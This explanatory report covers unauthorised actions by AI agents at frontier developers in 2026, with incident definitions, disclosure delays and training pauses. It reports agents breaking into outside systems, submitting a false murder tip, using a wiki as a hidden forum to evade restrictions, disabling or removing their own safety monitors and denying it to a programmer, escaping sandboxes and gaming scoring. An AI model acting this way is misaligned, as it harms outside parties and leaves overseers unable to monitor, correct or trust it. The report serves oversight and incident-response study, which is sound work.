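# Pauses and Incident Reports at Frontier AI Companies: What Developers Disclose, What the Law Requires, and What Inquiries Add

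## What counts as an agent incident, a pause and a disclosure?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Between July and October 2026, these four disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. The count comes from a TechRadar article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, who thinks the real number is probably above 80. In about half of the cases, an agent reached someone outside the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic also temporarily halted some of their training or testing. Who a company has to notify depends first on the type of event, and US officials have only just begun to define the terms for these types.

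In one of the milder cases, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and described it in a public post in October. The post did not name the agency; the number of applications came from the State Department, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026).

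### Agents, tests and training

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent opens a page, fills in a field, reads the result and carries on, often with nobody watching. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives the official US description of an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. It is a voluntary guide dated 16 October from three federal agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The agencies write "super intelligence"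 where most people write "artificial intelligence" because an executive order tells them to, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The term does not indicate how capable a system is.

An evaluation is a test in which the developer, or a firm it hires, sets the agent a task and scores the result. It usually runs in a test environment, a set of computers and web pages that stand in for real ones. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common kind of cybersecurity evaluation, the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve hidden text. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models compromised the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to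 the internet.

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is for an agent, each attempt is a run with working tools, so training can produce the same sort of event as an evaluation. Training can also entrench rule-breaking, because an attempt that reached the goal by a forbidden route may still score highly unless the developer has designed the scoring to catch it.

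Incidents can therefore happen long before a model has customers, and in some respects the risk is higher then. Developers want to know the most a model can do, so they test it without the safeguards of the finished product, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out. Anthropic wrote in its own assessment of the cybersecurity cases that the safeguards on its released models, including classifiers for cyber activity, would have added a layer of defence that these tests lacked. CISA has said the federal guide is meant particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

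The connection to the outside world matters as much as the safeguards. Some evaluations need the live internet because the developer wants to see how the agent handles real websites. In others, the developer mistakenly believes the connection is off. Anthropic's instructions in the capture-the-flag exercises described a simulation without internet access, so the models had been told that the real systems they encountered were simulated. Anthropic later rebuilt one of the scenarios as a true simulation and ran two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through it. Both took harmful actions much less often than the older Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is rightly cautious about applying this result to real settings, because in the rebuilt scenario that statement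 was true.

Incidents can also be too rare to find by sampling a handful of transcripts. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic reports reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity runs and finding three incidents across six of them. That is about one run in 23,500. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs in July, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The two figures are not comparable, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some of the providers' safeguards, whereas Anthropic was counting runs that it had intended to keep offline. Neither figure is a failure rate for the products that people buy.

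### Control incidents, cyber incidents and misuse

In their October guide, NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the guide defines a "control near-miss" as an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

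The visa applications fit most of this definition. Nobody told the model to file a real form, and giving it a practice form implied that it should practise only there. It is less clear whether the episode was "significant". Hoefer points out that an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer, so the applications could qualify even though the department processed none of them. But the agencies' definition sets no threshold for significance. Anthropic placed cases of this kind in a lower-severity class and said that they had minimal impact on the real world. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in October, described them as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. Hoefer says only that the episode is very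 similar to a control incident. That seems right, but a company could argue that it was not significant enough to count.

The agencies' examples suggest that the capture-the-flag cases can count as control incidents, even though one could argue that the models were following Anthropic's instructions to attack something in an environment that people had set up incorrectly. According to National Law Review, the examples include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, as well as unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised movement of physical machinery and unauthorised communication with outsiders.

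Another Anthropic case illustrates the difference between an incident and a near-miss. On 18 July a Claude model under test came across a website that asked for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, invented a tip and submitted it. The website's spam filter caught the message before any homicide investigator saw it. This was still an incident, because the model had communicated with an outside party without authorisation and only the recipient's filter limited the damage. If Anthropic's own controls had blocked the submission, it would be better described as a near-miss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of both kinds, because the combined record helps investigators find root causes that may not be apparent from a single accident.

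In a cybersecurity incident, a system or the information in it is the target. SecurityWeek reported that when CISA rehearsed its response to AI incidents with more than 50 experts in an earlier exercise, it concentrated on events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems connected with it. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble. One event can be both. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. The visa case was only a control incident, because the model sent forms to a website that accepts them from the public and did not break in. Eurasia Review points out that an account may have permission to use a tool while the task does not authorise every use of it. Ordinary access controls check whether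 the account has permission, but not whether the task authorises a particular use.

Misuse by an outsider is different again, because a person is directing the system towards a bad end. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists the roles that AI can play in an incident, including deceiving people on an attacker's behalf, for instance through more convincing phishing. An attacker can also hijack somebody else's agent through prompt injection, which means placing malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Security testers did this to Microsoft's 365 Copilot with an email and could then extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge. The three agencies treat the resulting behaviour as instructed, so they do not count prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor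 in the same way.

Mitiga's co-founder objects that this exclusion leaves a blind spot for potential victims. The objection has force for a company that finds a stranger's agent in its systems, because at first it makes little difference who directed the agent. The distinction matters a great deal to the developer, since a hijacked agent calls for better defences against attackers, while an agent that left its task unprompted calls for changes to training, monitoring or containment. But a tally of control incidents under the narrow definition will omit every hijacked agent. A definition based on harm produces a different tally. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* defines incidents as events involving agents that directly or indirectly cause harm, which includes a damaging prompt injection but might well exclude 20 visa forms that nobody processed.

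Federal officials have not settled on a single category. The Super Intelligence Force is looking at breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its restrictions) and agents that cross limits on their own. NIST is considering one set of guidance for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The plainer term "agent incident" covers any event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that cross limits set by its operator or a third party. It is slightly wider than the federal term, which covers only actions that cross the operator's limits.

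### Who learns of an incident, and when

A developer can report an incident to the party that the agent affected, to an authority or to the public. This report calls the first two notification, which may stay confidential, and the third public disclosure. The affected party needs enough detail to search its own records and repair what the agent changed. An authority can compare cases across companies, which no single developer can do. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, also distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. In the slides, incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

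All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and a US-listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear obligation to make it public if there is no data breach, no effect on investors, no harm to consumers and no rule for its particular industry.

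Every incident also has four dates: when it occurred, when somebody detected it, when the developer notified those concerned, and when the public heard. The model sent the Philadelphia tip on 18 July 2026, Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, and the press had reported it by 10 October. Detection took 72 days and notification another nine. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, nearly all of which came before detection. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have applied only to the nine days between detection and notification.

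Sources disagree on when the model filed the visa applications. PJ Media, a partisan outlet, cites a State Department official as saying that it filed 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece, drawing on foreign press reports, says it filed one in May 2026 and 19 in August 2026. Anthropic contacted officials on 8 October 2026, so the department heard about most of the filings about 14 months late by PJ Media's account, or about two months late by HuffPost Greece's.

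Developers often discover incidents when they review past activity. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company found the capture-the-flag cases, the earliest from April, in a review of old transcripts. The affected party may also detect an incident first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* records that Hugging Face detected the intruder in its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

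### What a company can pause

A company that says it has "paused" tells readers very little unless it specifies what it paused. A pause in training stops the process that adjusts the model, and it may cover a single run, a single method such as reinforcement learning, or all training. A pause in evaluation stops the tests that provide evidence about how the model behaves. A pause in internal use takes the model away from employees and automated systems inside the company, which often work with it before the public does. A pause in release keeps the model from customers, while all the other work may continue.

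The model filed the visa applications while it was being tested, so pausing evaluation would have prevented them and pausing release would not. But pausing evaluation would have meant learning less about the model. The three federal agencies also name these activities separately, advising a developer to start or resume training runs, evaluations or deployments only when its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

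Anthropic's response to the visa case was narrower than any of these pauses. It had already cut live internet access for its cybersecurity evaluations and some other high-risk ones. In October it extended the cut to all internal evaluations until Anthropic itself could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Tests can still run on replicas of websites.

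## Which incidents became public in 2026, and how long did it take?

The break-in at Hugging Face has the fullest record of dates of any agent incident in 2026, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days later without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI acknowledged them as its own on 21 July. Ten days was quick for that summer. Several other incidents took about three months to become public, and California alleges that most of OpenAI's incidents were still not public by mid-November.

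### Warning signs at OpenAI, May to July

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble back to a training run on 8 May. An agent in that run had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents but had no internet access to open them. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time trying to get past the restriction, and failed. On 12 May, an agent in another run was missing a file and left a note in internal software that many runs shared, asking other agents for it. By the next day, other agents had come across such notes and begun to write their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately were using the software as an improvised message board.

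On 26 May, agents reached the open internet from runs in which OpenAI had not allowed it, partly by using what they had read on the board. On the same day, OpenAI agents in an unrelated research project used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository (a shared project folder) on that site without permission. This happened more than six weeks before the July break-in that made the news, and OpenAI has found no evidence linking the two.

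People at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also saw that agents were using the shared software as a message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy traffic caused a complete outage of the software. After an alert on 5 July, responders found evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the software offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and told the vendor the next day. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were accessing the internet again.

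OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or see its significance. This explanation fits the late-May observation, which stayed with one team. It fits the 27 June alert less well, because the responders had identified the board that day, eight days before the July incident. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The break-in came largely from further runs of the evaluation that staff had allowed to continue in June.

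One could therefore reasonably say that OpenAI "detected" the problem in late May, on 27 June, on 5 July or on 19 July. Of these dates, only 19 July falls after the break-in.

### The break-in and the two announcements

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises a later reconstruction by Hugging Face, whose investigators traced some 17,600 actions by the agents from 9 to 13 July. The agents were active inside the company's own systems for about two and a half days of that period. According to Hugging Face, they opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to cybersecurity evaluations, and no other customer content.

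Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and published a notice on Thursday 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. The company had told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, but not which model powered it. The company suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. It did not suggest that the agents might have come from a test at a leading AI company.

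The day after the notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal network. Responders saw no connection with Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up and had found the same outside account, so the two companies were evidently dealing with the same incident. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were likely involved. Press coverage had meanwhile begun without identifying who was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), also from 20 July, described the case as apparently one of the first documented cyberattacks driven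 by an AI agent.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its models' role on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is accurate for OpenAI's own network. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems, begun to contain it and announced it. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to confirm that the two were connected.

On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and "a few accounts" in other evaluations. It said it was notifying the owners of the services. The technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the acknowledgement. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published an independent account of the models' behaviour.

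### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's acknowledgement prompted Anthropic to review old transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post, and stopped running such evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found the capture-the-flag cases, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It notified the organisations and its testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July and published an account on 30 July.

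At one of the three organisations, a model extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact. In another case, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, a model compromised an organisation's internet-facing application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the other when it published its account.

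The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic does not give the day, so detection could have taken anywhere from 85 to 114 days. In a follow-up letter that the Office of Rep. Casar published, members of Congress stressed this gap of roughly three months and that the review started only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Their criticism is fair, because Anthropic had had the transcripts since the runs and found all three incidents within two days of starting to look. Anthropic itself wrote that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

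*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had found a fourth instance of a model accessing outside systems without authorisation. On Friday 9 October, Anthropic and the Philadelphia police described the false murder tip of 18 July. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms.

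The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, and the two met the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic also told the White House. The company said it had ended the automated process responsible and added another check for future tests.

### OpenAI's other cases

Outsiders uncovered the next large OpenAI case. In May and June, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters investigation, the agents turned parts of the site into a forum where they discussed how to complete technical tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit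 Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. Reuters published its investigation on 4 September.

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is circumstantial but fairly strong. About half of the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, though anyone can choose a username. Server logs pointed largely to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site after the activity. Reuters also had two sources familiar with the matter, and OpenAI did not deny in its replies that the agents were its own. The company objected that it had not seen the researchers' report and, citing its own analysis, disputed that the episode amounted to hacking. It also said the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident.

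A moderator of the German wiki started deleting the agents' pages in June, and agents responded by creating backup pages, but the pattern and its apparent source went undetected until late August. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the edits themselves as undetected until then. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI officials had known of the episode for weeks before Reuters published its story. La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán*, a fuller version of the Reuters story, cites four people who said that attempts to widen the internal investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

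Three weeks later, on Friday 25 September, OpenAI itself disclosed that it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer, in which agents searching US federal websites had gone beyond what people had asked of them in gathering and distributing information. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, adds that Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had separately described a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI, though the company had not confirmed this. Within hours of its own disclosure, OpenAI announced a pause in training.

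A more recent incident occurred on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got out of its restricted environment and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI had reported the incident by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). According to IBTimes UK, California later alleged that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in.

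The October incidents affected OpenAI itself. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* covers a report that the company released on 20 October about two internal coding jobs. On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off safety alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat application and took this as permission to switch off the alerts. On 6 October an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It did not yet know whether the models had been overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. A developer that relies on monitoring to find incidents can miss those in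 which an agent has disabled it.

Meta and Google also disclosed cases, which are among the roughly 30 that TechRadar's contributor counted between July and October. Some incidents also arose during outside evaluations. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported on 5 August that agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations.

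### The delays compared

The table lists the main dated cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in the order they became public. It leaves out the visa applications because sources disagree about when the model filed them. "Detected" is the date the developer recognised the incident, even if the affected party noticed something earlier. Delays run from the first day of each incident and appear as a range where only the month is known. A blank cell means the information is unknown.

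| Incident | Occurred (2026) | Detected | Affected party notified | Public | Who made it public first | Days to detection | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; source named 21 July | Affected party | 9 | 5; source named after 10 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July | Developer | 85–114 | 91–120 |
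| German wiki (OpenAI, according to Reuters) | May–June | Weeks before publication | | 4 September | Outside researchers, through the press | | 96–126 |
| Fourth case of unauthorised access (Anthropic) | | | | By 10 September | Developer | | |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | Summer | | | 25 September | Developer | | |
| Outside chatbot (OpenAI) | 20 September | 20 September | | By 25 September | Developer | 0 | 5 at most |
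| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Developer and affected party, same day | 72 | 83 |
| Safety alerts switched off (OpenAI) | 3 October | | Internal | 20 October | Developer | | 17 |
| Monitor removed (OpenAI) | 6 October | | Internal | 20 October | Developer | | 14 |
| Australian government websites (OpenAI, alleged) | | | | By 16 November | | | |

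Where all the dates are known, most of the longer delays came before the company detected the incident. The false tip took 83 days to become public, and Anthropic did not know about it for 72 of them. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the three break-ins, then six days to publish it. Notification was faster still. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic took three days in one case and nine in the other. In the German wiki incident, by contrast, OpenAI knew for weeks and published nothing before the press did, if Reuters' sources are right.

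### Who finds incidents

The first publisher is known for nine of the ten rows. The developer published first in six and on the same day as the affected party in a seventh. Developers have an advantage because they hold the transcripts and logs. The organisations whose systems Claude models entered could not have known that a test at an AI company was responsible, and two of them had not noticed anything wrong.

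But developers deserve less credit than the count suggests, because the searches that produced several of these disclosures began with someone else's discovery. Anthropic opened its review because of OpenAI's post, which came five days after Hugging Face announced the same break-in. There is no way to tell whether OpenAI would have published within a day if Hugging Face had kept quiet. The wiki case gives some reason to doubt it, since no victim had come forward and OpenAI was not the first to disclose it. OpenAI says it has acted in good faith and disclosed the relevant incidents.

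Affected parties differ in how well they can detect an incident. Hugging Face is an AI company with a security team and automated analysis, and the agents took thousands of actions on its systems in a few days. A volunteer moderator can see and delete unwanted edits, but can't easily work out that thousands of them come from one developer's training runs. At the Philadelphia police, a filter treated the tip as ordinary spam. The moderator and the police each limited the damage without learning what had caused it.

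Outside researchers can find only incidents that leave public traces. Von Arx and Byrd could read the wiki's edits because the site is open, but they could not have seen an intrusion into a company's private database. No government body was the first to publish any of the dated cases, unless one counts the Philadelphia police, who learned of their case from Anthropic.

### The cases that are missing

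The table includes only incidents that someone detected and someone then disclosed. The number of public cases is therefore the true number of incidents multiplied by two fractions that the table does not give: the share of incidents that anyone detects, and the share of detected incidents that anyone makes public.

One side of a lawsuit has now supplied a rough figure for the second fraction. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents by the time of the suit. If so, the public knew of about a third at most. Inc. Russia also reports an allegation that OpenAI privately notified dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents,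 some involving access to employees' personal data, and that most of these episodes had not been public before.

No court has tested these claims. The "more than 80" alleged losses of control may not all have been successful attacks, since some may have stayed inside OpenAI's own systems or had no effect. The suit's examples include Hugging Face, the Australian sites, the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as well as OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The figure makes the estimate by Mitiga's co-founder look cautious, because he put the real total for four developers at probably above 80, and California alleges that many at OpenAI alone.

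Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. This figure is better evidence of how much material the companies had yet to sort through than of how many incidents occurred, so it does not belong in the total. An investigation starts with everything that looks suspicious, and most of it may turn out to be harmless or to be many records of one event. Anthropic's first review covered more than 141,000 runs and found three incidents.

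The first fraction, the share of incidents that anyone detects, is unknown, but the dates are one reason to think it was low for a long time. Every case in the table became public on or after 16 July, although the earliest occurred in April, and Anthropic found its April incident only when it searched in late July. The increase in disclosures therefore resulted at least partly from more searching, and it does not show that agents began to misbehave more often in the summer.

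The delays in the table are probably too short for a similar reason. Cases from 2026 that take a year to find cannot yet appear in it, so quick discoveries are overrepresented. Incidents from the end of the year are also more likely to be missing. The latest incident in the table occurred on 6 October, and the California suit of November concerns earlier events. If an incident from November or December 2026 took as long to become public as the false tip or the three break-ins did, it would appear between late January and April 2027.

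## What did the companies pause, and what let them restart?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused particular kinds of training, testing or internal use, mostly for a few weeks or less. None of that year's pauses stopped all of a company's AI development, and each company decided for itself when to restart. In several cases, outsiders heard of a pause only after it had ended.

| What stopped | Stated trigger | Length | Made public |
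|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-horizon model (OpenAI) | Unwanted actions during internal use | Not stated | 20 July, after it ended |
| Tool-using work in research clusters (OpenAI) | Hugging Face break-in | Lifted in stages | 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release (OpenAI) | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's capabilities | Two weeks | 18 August, after it ended |
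| Largest planned reinforcement learning run (OpenAI) | The same | Until 28 August | 18 August, while in force |
| Cyber evaluations of unreleased models (Anthropic) | Break-ins at three organisations | Brief for internal tests; 39 days at most for external ones | By 31 August |
| Higher-risk training environments (Anthropic) | The same | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | 31 August |
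| Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models (OpenAI) | Agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | 6 to 11 days | 25 September, while in force |

### A model that kept trying

The earliest of these pauses, which was unrelated to Hugging Face, involved an OpenAI model built to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the company's limited internal use of the model. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, it was told to post its results only on the company's chat application, but it published them on the public code-sharing site GitHub instead. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and later used it in record-setting entries of their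 own.

OpenAI suspended all internal use of the model. It created new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it had not timed out. An outside reviewer might have graded that more harshly, but OpenAI mentions no outside review. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the post appeared.

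### OpenAI after Hugging Face

OpenAI's next halts overlapped. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped inference (running a model rather than training it) in its research clusters wherever the model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, and staff then decided workload by workload what else could resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved.

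A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI tightened the rules for working with Astra and kept a significant number of Astra and cyber workloads paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites an official who said the company voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the model's release. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

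OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. If the hold on the largest run began when OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. OpenAI has not made clear how much work the hold interrupted, because it described the run as "planned" in August but as "restarted" in September.

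The restart conditions were just as loose. OpenAI named the kinds of safeguard it wanted, such as isolation from the internet, but set no measurable level that would allow the run to proceed. Its most concrete published evidence concerned the release of Astra. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and left security infrastructure within reach as bait. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the bait in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the simulation tested only one kind of misbehavior, and on 6 October an internal coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor.

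OpenAI also introduced a rule for future pauses. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

### Anthropic's quieter halts

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, when it began searching old transcripts. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment here is a training task together with its tools and scoring.

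Internal cyber evaluations resumed first. By then, Anthropic had built an automated detector that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and checked recent transcripts for escapes. It found that models had exploited configuration mistakes, but none of these had led to outside systems being compromised.

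Before restarting external evaluations, Anthropic asked its testing partners to run tests without internet access by default and to confirm beforehand that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. An agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere for an answer. Anthropic also asked partners to phrase limits as orders ("do not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("you have no internet access"). This is an easy and sensible correction, since the description was false in the three break-ins.

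Most of the paused training restarted with a similar detector, but some environments had to wait for a manual review or a better version of the detector. Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR, but it was to cover the incidents themselves, and the evaluations and most of the training had already restarted.

The same post describes two earlier interventions. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its scoring, and went back to an earlier saved version. In April, it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and reinstated the flagged ones only after staff had fixed them. Anthropic does not say that training itself stopped during the freeze.

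### Why did OpenAI pause in September?

The Associated Press connects the September pause with cases involving agents on government websites. Its report, published by the Los Angeles Times as *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), says OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing those cases. OpenAI's incident report instead connects the pause with a case on 20 September, in which an agent put about 20 questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and "subsequently decided" to pause other work, according to the passage quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the same explanation as OpenAI.

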